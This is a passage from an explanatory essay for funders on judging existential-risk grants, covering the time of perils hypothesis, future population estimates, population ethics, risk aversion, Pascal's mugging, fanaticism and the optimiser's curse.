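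The response that Thorstad thinks most promising is the time of perils hypothesis: extinction risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level for good. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is r this century and r_low in every century afterwards, survival is worth v/r_low, and the gain becomes

fr × v/r_low

If the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 20v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stayed at 20%. Doubling this century's risk now also doubles the gain, because that risk no longer cancels out. Most people expect this when they hear that a danger is serious, but it holds only because the danger is temporary. An applicant who puts the risk at 20% per century and gives no reason for it to fall implies that humanity will probably die out within a few centuries even if the grant succeeds.

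The risk also has to fall soon. The next table shows how the gain from cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth depends on how long the dangerous period lasts.

| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

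(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two centuries of danger and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.)

Sagan thought that humanity had gained power faster than wisdom, and that the danger would pass once wisdom caught up. Ord compares humanity to a young person and suggests that it may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would happen or how much it would help. Unity, for example, would have a limited effect on countries' motives. A country with 5% of the world's population has about 5% of the world's reason to prevent extinction, so uniting all countries would make that reason at most twenty times stronger, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is two hundredfold. Risk need not fall in proportion to the strength of the motive, so this doesn't refute Ord, but it shows how large a change the hypothesis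 requires.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument, which Thorstad considers the best of those he examines. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow for similar reasons. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises risk and the output of a safety sector lowers it. Under a range of assumptions, the best policy eventually drives the risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

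Thorstad objects that the risks pessimists worry about most, from AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology and not from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but no country has much reason to pay for the whole world's protection, and the people who cite high risks usually complain that governments spend far too little.

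Space settlement is another possibility, because a disaster on one planet might not affect the others. It would help most with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural existential risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 in total. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but Thorstad expects those to take millennia, and at a risk of 20% per century, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen first.

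Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since AI is the one route by which risk might plausibly fall within decades. AI systems could in principle detect attacks, design defences and enforce agreements better than any government has. But they could also enforce a permanent tyranny, and developing a system powerful enough to suppress every other danger would itself be among the greatest dangers.

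None of these arguments comes close to showing that risk will fall two hundredfold. And if risk is high today because technology has become so powerful, more powerful technology could push it higher.

### Three corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad also argues that well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk contain three mistakes, each of which inflates the estimate.

**Treating a billion years as one gamble.** Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a change in the chance that humanity survives all ten million centuries. A project that adds this much must leave the chance at 10⁻⁸ or higher, and even a chance of 10⁻⁸ requires an average extinction risk of less than two in a million per century. Someone who thinks that the risk this century is 15% to 20% must therefore expect the risk per century to fall about 100,000-fold. The tiny reduction in cumulative risk thus requires an enormous reduction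 in the risk of each period, and people not yet born would have to bring about nearly all of it. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the goal is an average of one in a million, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated the value of their $250 billion biosecurity programme without discounting the future. They assumed that Earth's population would stay at 10 billion for a million years unless a biological catastrophe killed everyone. This ignores background risk, which is the extinction risk that remains from other hazards and in later periods. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century and assumes that the programme affects only the present century.

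| Chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life | Cost after both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities is about $100 per year of life. Most of the original figures are below that, but none of the adjusted ones are. If the total risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, the programme beats the benchmark only on the highest of the three estimates of biological risk.

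Estimates like Bostrom's are based on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, and they assume that people will fill the available space. Demographers instead estimate how many children people will actually have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in most rich countries it has been too low for decades to keep the population steady. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction. MacAskill's comparable figure, based on a steady population of 10 billion, was 50 million billion.

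Thorstad considers two obvious objections. Groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population, but fertility is falling in those groups too, and children often don't share their parents' views on family size. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop fertility from falling. These replies are reasonable for the next century or two but much weaker over thousands of years, when even a small inherited tendency to have more children could spread. If the low projection is right, though, raising the birth rate could add more future lives than preventing extinction would.

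Even rapid space settlement does not remove the problem. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and compared spending $1 million on its survival with spending the same sum on health. Spending on survival was the better choice if the extinction risk was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumed that settlers would take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15%.

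### What a small chance of safety is worth

The main reply is that preventing extinction can still have enormous expected value if a funder gives a safe and crowded future only a small probability. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a blog post responding to the three corrections, supposes a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible. It then supposes a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would reach that state before something else killed everyone. Together, these assumptions divide the value of preventing extinction by 100. If the future might hold 10⁵² happy lives, that still leaves 10⁵⁰ in expectation. Assuming a 1% chance that people will want to fill the galaxy divides the value by only another 100.

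The reasoning about averages is correct, and it works with modest numbers as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk drops from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v = 2.09v

That is about twenty times the value if there were no chance of reaching safety, and almost all of it comes from the less likely case. A funder who shares Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils would therefore have to be almost certain that it is false before ignoring it.

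But the reply also gives the applicant more to defend. The commenter mhendric observed that the case used to need only a dangerous technology and a large future population. It now also needs a technology that can permanently remove nearly all other risks, which fewer funders believe in. Another commenter, Arepo, noted that in ordinary life larger promised rewards are usually less likely to arrive, and saw no reason for astronomical ones to be different. Arepo thought space settlement was a better reason than AI to expect lasting safety, because a civilisation spread over several star systems would be very hard to destroy completely. Once the answer depends on multiplying 10⁵² by a guessed probability, it also depends on the separate question of whether to trust very small probabilities at all.

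In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) expects that when a project makes near-term extinction less likely, most of the probability shifts to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later, and almost none to futures with trillions of descendants. Measured effects of charitable projects generally fade within decades, and Grilo sees no reason to assume that the effects of reducing extinction risk would last for ever.

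Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that saving someone's life does add a lot to their life expectancy, unless it delays death by only a few moments. Another commenter, finm, imagined a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. Helping that person survive the week would probably give them decades more life.

The right comparison depends on the hazard. Deflecting a large asteroid on course for Earth is like the week on the raft, because another is unlikely to come for millions of years. Stopping one group from releasing an engineered pathogen is closer to what Grilo has in mind, because the knowledge remains and another group could try the following year. Applicants should therefore explain what would prevent the danger from returning.

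This table applies these assumptions to the invented request, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Except in the second and last rows, each future century has 10 billion lives, based on 8 billion people being alive at a time and each living for 80 years.

| If humanity survives this century | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8,000 | $1,250 |
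| 30 billion more people are born, and then no more | 38,000 | about $260 |
| Risk is 20% in every century | 50,000 | $200 |
| Risk is 1% in every century | 1 million | $10 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% per century | 10 million | $1 |
| Nothing else goes wrong for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10 billion | $0.001 |

Counting future generations lowers the request's cost per life saved in every row, and every row is below the $3,500 to $5,500 that GiveWell's top charities need to save a life. These comparisons leave out the effects on later generations of saving a child from malaria. The difference between $200 and a tenth of a cent comes entirely from beliefs about future centuries, which nobody can observe. The cautious figure of $200, which assumes a 20% risk in every century, also depends on what the 1% measures. If it is the chance of a catastrophe, and only one catastrophe in ten kills everyone,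 the cost rises to about $1,750.

### Whether possible people count

On the total view, extinction is so bad mainly because it prevents an immense number of good lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only by being better for particular people. Someone who never exists is not deprived of anything, so the missing generations are not a loss to anybody. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that it matters morally whether people make others happy, but not whether they create more happy people. For a funder who agrees, the first row of the table is the relevant one.

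Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. Parfit showed that the total view ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives, a result he called the repugnant conclusion. Person-affecting views have trouble with choices that affect who is born. If a government adopts a policy that ruins the climate in 200 years, the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the ruined climate would not have existed without it. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy harmed none of them as long as their lives are worth living, yet most people think it was wrong.

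Many people also believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life, but that nobody is obliged to create a happy one. This seemingly moderate position threatens the case for preventing extinction. If future misery counts against humanity's survival and future happiness does not count in its favour, almost any long future looks bad.

A funder can reject the total view and still care about extinction for reasons beyond the deaths. *High risk, low reward* mentions several that philosophers have proposed: people's projects would remain unfinished, every nation, culture and family would end, and there would be no more art or science. These reasons do not get stronger in proportion to the number of future people, so they cannot support a calculation like Bostrom's. But they may well justify paying more than $1,250 per life.

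It is also possible to count future lives but give them less weight the later they come. Discounting by 1% a year makes a life 500 years from now worth less than a hundredth of a life today, which removes nearly all of the distant future's value. Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because of their date, since suffering is no milder for happening later. (The chance that later people will not exist is a good reason to discount, but the risk of extinction in Thorstad's model already covers it.)

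### Whether the future will be good

Even on the total view, preventing extinction is good for the long run only if the future contains more good than bad. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that nobody may be able to know whether it will. Forecasts quickly become less accurate the further ahead they extend. In two decades of studying expert political predictions, Philip Tetlock found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, and official climate and population projections stop after 80 to 130 years. Kruus also uses Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can know today what they will discover later.

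Kruus reasons that if these arguments leave people completely ignorant about whether the future will be good or bad, people should give the two equal probability. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of people alive now. A funder with a less extreme view can discount the future's value instead. If bad futures would be as bad as good ones would be good, and p is the chance of a good one, the future is worth 2p − 1 times as much as one certain to be good. At p = 55%, this factor is one tenth, so the million expected lives in the table for a risk of 1% per century become the equivalent of 100,000.

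How much it matters whether the future will be good on balance depends on how many people there will be. In Kruus's calculations, a future with 10¹⁸ people has an expected value of at least 10¹⁴ good lives if the chance that it is good on balance is just 50.01%, whereas a future with 30 billion people can't reach that value even if it is certain to be good. Doubt about whether the future will be good therefore does little to lower the largest estimates unless the chance of a good future is close to 50% or below it.

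Complete ignorance about whether the future will be good is hard to defend. People generally try to make their own lives better and have some success, and nothing comparable pushes towards misery. We don't know what people will invent in a thousand years, but that is no reason to think they will be as likely to use it to hurt themselves as to help themselves. Kruus raises a more troubling point, that humans might not be the only ones who matter. Many philosophers believe that most farmed animals have lives worse than not existing, and future people could create vast numbers of digital minds without caring how they fare. A funder who puts much weight on animals may reasonably conclude that a future like the present would be bad on balance, and that human survival is worth securing only if people are likely to treat other creatures better.

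### Choosing cautiously

In an expected value calculation, a small chance of a wonderful result exactly offsets an equal chance of an equally terrible one. Many people are more cautious, and Pettigrew shows that caution can reverse the case for survival. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one version, a person takes the probability p of getting an outcome at least as good as some level and replaces it with p^1.5. Such a person would rather see 36 new species of bird for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

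Pettigrew imagines four futures for humanity:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but much shorter | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

On ordinary expected value, the long happy future counts for a thousand times as much as the long miserable one, because it is a thousand times as likely. The cautious rule lowers the weight on the happy future from one in a million to one in a billion and raises the weight on the miserable one to about 1.5 in a billion, so the miserable future now counts for more. Pettigrew assumes that a donation to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one slightly more likely, by a third as much as it raises the chance of the happy one, since efforts to make the future happy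 may only make it long. On these assumptions, a cautious donor should prefer a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity.

Pettigrew extends this to donors who are not cautious themselves. He thinks a mountain guide deciding for a roped party should give extra weight to the wishes of any climbers who are averse to risk, and turn back. Most people are averse to risk, so a donor who acts on everyone's behalf should be cautious too.

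Pettigrew says that this argument is not definitive, and many readers will take it as proof that something is wrong with the theory. But they can resist the conclusion without rejecting caution, because it depends on the assumption that the donation makes the miserable future more likely. If the donation left that probability unchanged and only replaced extinction with better outcomes, every version of Buchak's theory would recommend it. Pettigrew also considers the idea that a happy future would contain great art and science, while a miserable one would contain nothing as bad as these are good. A cautious funder can still support human survival, but has reason to prefer projects that also make terrible futures less likely.

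### Improving the future instead of securing it

MacAskill agrees that the long-run future matters enormously, but thinks people who care about it have focused too much on making sure humanity survives. *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and flourishing means improving the future that follows if humanity avoids them.

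Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) turns this into a formula. Let S be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and F the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best future that is feasible. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F. Suppose that S is 80% and F is 10%:

- The future is now worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one.
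- Removing all the risk would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 points.
- Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points.

Solving the second problem would do 36 times as much good as solving the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every existential risk this century.

This result comes from the low value of F, which reflects a belief that even a future most people would call good could fall far short of the best one, for example because people used the resources of space badly or denied rights to digital minds. With S at 65% and F at 50%, the ratio is only 1.9.

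The essay also gives a reason why preventing a catastrophe might be worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they saved has an expected value of 1.9% of the best, not the 10% average of the two cases. This reduction is largest for hazards that come from bad government and close to zero for asteroids, which are just as likely to strike a well-run world.

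The loss from human extinction might also be smaller than Parfit supposed. The essay considers it more likely than not that, if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. It also gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. These are guesses, but if correct, they lower the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill only humans.

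Since 2025 some longtermists have moved towards other risks, partly for reasons like these. Forethought concedes that if the argument fails, it probably fails on tractability. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research, but rights for digital minds and rules for settling space need laws, and often treaties, which depend on people who may not care about the problem or may lose out if it is solved. AI could also advance so quickly that a new field would have no time to produce anything useful.

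In the S × F model, the hypothetical grant raises S by one in a million. If S is 80% and F is 10%, a rival project would add the same value by raising F by one part in 8 million of the value of the best feasible future. That is a much smaller change, but nobody has shown how to achieve it for $10 million, or how to check afterwards whether a project had done so.

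## Deciding when probabilities are tiny or poorly known

Bostrom's figure is a tenth of a cent per future life. If the grant's chance of success were a million times smaller than the applicant says, each expected life would cost $1,000, which is still less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If large enough stakes can make up for any low probability, an applicant hardly needs evidence that the project works.

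### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this worry with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more money. Pascal refuses because he thinks that the more the mugger promises, the less likely the money is to arrive.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers and to be able to grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep the promise, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

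10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 expected happy days, for the price of one

Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet. Because he believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, a large enough promised reward would have persuaded him at any probability above zero. The reward is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't explain the result.

The mugger chooses the reward after hearing what probability the victim assigns to it. A funder can watch for the same pattern in an applicant who answers every doubt about a project's chances by claiming that a larger future is at stake. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without magic, in which a stranger in a pub argues for a free pint using plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it.

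### The cost of every rule

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to replace expected value as the rule for tiny probabilities, even though many people conclude that it must be wrong. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

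There are three ways to respond, and each has a serious cost:

| Response | What it commits you to |
|---|---|
| Take every swap ("recklessness") | Giving up any sure good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of something vast |
| Stop at some point ("timidity") | Refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk |
| Approve each swap but not the whole series | Saying that A is better than B, and B better than C, but A is not better than C |

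The usual timid approach puts a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra happy years hardly matter. A similar limit is hard to believe for suffering, since another year of agony seems as bad as the one before. A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes today's choices depend on people nobody can affect. If enough people had already lived well on distant planets, the world would be near its ceiling and saving humanity would add little.

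Philosophers also call recklessness "fanaticism", and *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for accepting it. Wilkinson admits it seems absurd, but says intuitions about small probabilities are poor guides. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an example about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose a donor prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives. The donor judges outcomes by the total value of everything good and bad in history, but doesn't know how well people lived in the Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals.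 It is very hard to deny that such an option is better, so the donor should take the long shot. Yet if the donor spent years learning exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, they would return to the safe option whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it is more absurd to make a choice you know you would reverse whatever you learned than to accept fanaticism.

But fanatics have a version of the same problem. Suppose a gamble saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the expected total is infinite, although the gamble always saves a finite number. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore swap any result, however good, for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness in general conflicts with very plausible principles for cases like this one. In *On two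 arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither the Indus Valley argument nor a related one persuasive.

Every known rule for making decisions with tiny or poorly known probabilities has a serious drawback. A funder can therefore refuse to act on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, or follow expected value and act on it, without making an elementary mistake.

### Whether extinction appeals are long shots

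The invented request contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The chance of extinction this century is 1%, and the chance that this grant prevents extinction is one in a million. Someone who calls concern about extinction a Pascal's mugging may be thinking of the grant's chance of preventing it, while an advocate who replies that the risk is far from tiny is citing the chance of extinction itself.

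One in a million is small, but people act on smaller chances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting. Suppose that a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The vote is then worth $30,000 in expectation, and few people would call the voter a fanatic. The grant's chance of making a difference is ten times higher. (A donor who contributes $1,000 of the $10 million has only a one in 10 billion chance, but the same is true of anyone who joins a large enough effort.)

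The comparison supports acting on a small probability, but it doesn't show that the applicant's probability is right. A voter knows that officials will count the votes and that enough votes will decide the result. Polls and past margins help show how close the contest is. Nothing similar supports the claim that $10 million cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10,000. The project could have no effect, or it could increase the risk.

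Small chances also average out less well in reducing extinction risk than in most charity. One common objection to maximising expected value is that people live only once, and so can't count on a long shot succeeding. Wilkinson replies that many people are making moral decisions, and over enough separate gambles some long shots will succeed. But grants to prevent extinction all bear on a single outcome, whether humanity survives. At 80,000 Hours' rate, 10,000 grants like the invented one would together cost $100 billion and remove one percentage point of risk. There would still be a 99% chance that all of them together made no difference to whether humanity survived. That doesn't make them a waste, but a funder shouldn't expect that making many such grants will ensure that some succeed.

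Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that ignoring very small probabilities would protect people from Pascal's mugging without undermining the case for concern about the far future. That claim is plausible for the invented request if the cutoff is below one in a million, but less plausible for arguments that also depend on humanity filling the galaxy.

### The best of many estimates

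The larger problem is that the one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Even when estimates are right on average, a funder who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that was overestimated, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

*Optimizer's curse*, another entry from the same forum, quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect in 2006. Three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The curse is weaker when one option is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation results in their paper but confirmed this pattern.

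The curse gets worse with more options. Suppose a funder compares ten projects that each truly cost $5,000 per life, and a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of three. The best of the ten will usually appear to cost around $900 per life. With 100 projects, the best will appear to cost around $300. A funder might therefore see the invented request's $1,250 after searching through a handful of projects that are no better than malaria nets. This happens even if nobody exaggerates, and any bias in the estimates adds to the effect.

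### Karnofsky's adjustment

The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before seeing it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, recommended this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). His first example is that most people would trust 200 restaurant reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three averaging 5. A beer-rating website builds this into its rankings by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66. This gives a beer with three perfect reviews a score of 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 a score of 4.70.

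For charities, Karnofsky uses a formula that Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out for him. If the prior and the error both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (its standard deviation squared). Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives

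(1 + 10/100) ÷ (1 + 1/100) = 1.09

and an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 gives

(1 + 100/10,000) ÷ (1 + 1/10,000) = 1.01

The second claim is ten times larger but moves the answer less, because its error has grown in proportion. The size of the error matters far more than the size of the claim:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
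| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.01 |

When the error always equals the estimate, the adjusted value peaks at about 1.2, for an estimate of about 2.4, and then falls back towards 1. Karnofsky's example has a prior mean of zero, so an estimate of X has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). This falls as X rises above 1, so Pascal's mugger lowers the adjusted value of his offer by promising a larger payoff.

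The same calculation works for the invented request. On a scale where malaria nets, at $4,500 per life, score 1, the prior again has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The request's estimated cost-effectiveness is 3.6 times that of nets. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 3.6, the adjusted score is 1.19, or about $3,800 per life. Bostrom's figure of a tenth of a cent per life implies 4.5 million times the cost-effectiveness of nets. If its error is equally large, the adjusted figure is almost exactly $4,500.

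Karnofsky objects to taking rough estimates literally, and this objection is compatible with maximising expected value. Toby Ord made this point in a comment on Karnofsky's post, where he agreed that estimates need adjusting but disagreed about the prior. A funder should also ask whether the applicant has already made a similar adjustment, because adjusting again would count the same doubt twice.

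### How much depends on the prior

These results depend largely on assuming a normal distribution. Its tails are so thin that, under this assumption, a project 100 times better than average is practically impossible, and no realistic amount of evidence could show otherwise. In the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Carl Shulman pointed out that such projects exist. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones.

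Shulman also derived an absurd consequence from a normal prior on cost-effectiveness. If humanity has a long and populous future, the search for dangerous asteroids was immensely cost-effective. A normal prior rules out immense cost-effectiveness, so it implies that humanity has no such future. The track record of charities, on which the prior is based, should not let anyone predict the fate of the species.

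Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior was more defensible and that his general conclusions would survive. A log-normal prior applies the bell curve to the logarithm of cost-effectiveness, which allows for more outstanding projects. Under this prior, those conclusions survive only in part. Suppose that true values typically differ from a median of 1 by a factor of about three, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The average project is then worth 1.9, because a few excellent ones raise the average. An estimate of 10 gives an expected value of 2.7, one of 100 gives 4.3, and one of 10,000 gives 10.7. Larger claims do now raise the expected value more, but a claim a thousand times larger only quadruples it.

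The size of the error still matters a great deal. On the same prior, an estimate of 4.5 million gives an expected value of about 36 if the typical error is a factor of ten, but only 2.9 if it is a factor of 1,000. For a calculation that includes the population of the next billion years, the factor is surely closer to 1,000 than to ten.

*On priors*, an essay on how good charitable projects tend to be, considers the log-normal and Pareto distributions the most reasonable priors. On a Pareto distribution, the chance that a project is at least X times as good as the worst is X^(−α). If α is 1.5, a project ten times as good is about 32 times as rare, so a project claimed to be that good needs stronger evidence but can still be the best choice. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the value of outstanding projects grows at least as fast as their rarity. The largest claim then tends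 to dominate, as in Pascal's mugging.

There isn't enough data to settle which prior is right for extinction work. The beer website can use its average rating as a prior because people have rated thousands of beers. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes two papers that used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which learns the prior from a whole group of similar options. Nobody has a group of extinction grants with known results. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) is sceptical of the proposed fixes because they replace a hard problem with the harder one of choosing a prior.

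Allowing for error doesn't fully defeat Pascal's mugger either. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) imagines that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell which is which, so whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger demands something worth one day to Pascal and promises a reward that would give him a 50% expected profit if his guess were right. When he guesses high, the offer is worth only 0.75 of a day, and he should refuse. When he guesses low, the mugger has to promise so much more that the offer is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should pay, even though this mugger looks less honest. Corrections like this raise the reward a mugger has to promise, but some finite reward is always enough.

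### What a funder can do

One option is to discount, most crudely by ignoring any chance below a fixed threshold, but the decision then depends on how the applicant divides up the work. A threshold of one in 100,000 excludes the invented grant but admits a programme of 100 identical grants. Discounting according to the quality of the evidence is better. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it mostly deals with the optimiser's curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically, though not always consistently. It plans to check more routinely how sensitive its results are to those inputs. Karnofsky warns against just multiplying an estimate by 10% or 1% to be safe, since a very rough estimate may need a far larger cut.

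A funder can also cap the share of its budget that it spends on long shots. A foundation that spends $200 million a year and caps them at 5% could fund the invented request but no other long shot that year. The cap has little theory behind it, and it will be much too low if the applicant is right. But it limits how much the funder can spend because of any one argument, however large the numbers in it, and the funder can use it without solving a problem that philosophers haven't solved.

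Paying for better evidence is often the best choice when the estimate is high and the error is large. In the normal model, cutting the error on an estimate of 10 from 10 to 3 raises the adjusted value from 1.09 to 1.9, if the estimate stays at 10. Four independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would raise it to 1.35, and 25 would raise it to 2.8. The estimates must be independent, but many calculations about extinction start from the same risk figures by Toby Ord. GiveWell recommends examining a project from different angles rather than repeating the same kind of calculation. No study can observe a fall in extinction risk itself, but a study for the invented request might test whether the equipment works or whether officials would use it.

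Finally, a funder can accept the expected value. The case for the invented request doesn't need astronomical numbers. At one in a million, and counting only people alive today, it costs $1,250 per expected life saved at face value and perhaps $3,800 after adjustment. Accepting expected value leads to fanaticism only when the case depends on ever larger futures to make up for ever smaller chances. A funder known to accept such cases should expect to receive many. Karnofsky warned that if donors took estimates at face value, charities would have every incentive to announce enormous figures and disclose nothing that might lower them.

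## Finding out whether an area is neglected

The hypothetical applicant says that others spend only $100 million a year on the hazard. A funder can check that figure but can't check the chance of extinction. However, "neglected" can mean either that an area gets little money or that it gets less than it should. Applicants often show that spending is low and then write as though they had shown that it is too low.

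### How the count changes the answer

To check whether an area is neglected, a funder has to define what belongs to the field and choose whether to count money, people or publications. The count has to cover governments and companies as well as charities, and include money that others have already promised. The funder then has to find a fair comparison for the total.

The applicant says that $10 million, a 10% increase on $100 million, will solve 0.01% of the problem. Suppose that the ratio between those two percentages stays the same at any level of funding. (Whether it does is a question about returns, which belongs to estimating what the next dollar does.) The cost per life then rises in step with the money already there. The larger totals in this table are invented too:

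| What the funder counts | Money already there | Increase from $10 million | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for exactly this kind of project | $20 million | 50% | $250 |
| All charitable money aimed at the hazard | $100 million | 10% | $1,250 |
| The same, plus governments and companies | $600 million | 1.7% | $7,500 |
| The same, plus money promised for next year | $900 million | 1.1% | about $11,300 |

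If others are spending more than $440 million, the request costs more than $5,500 per life, the top of GiveWell's range. So the funder only needs enough evidence to tell whether others' spending is above or below $440 million, not an exact total.

The $250 in the top row is misleading because any field looks neglected if an applicant defines it narrowly enough while still claiming the importance of the whole problem. An applicant who wants to develop germicidal lamps can truthfully say that hardly anyone funds them. But if lamps could remove at most a tenth of the hazard, the importance figure has to shrink tenfold too, which raises the cost to $2,500.

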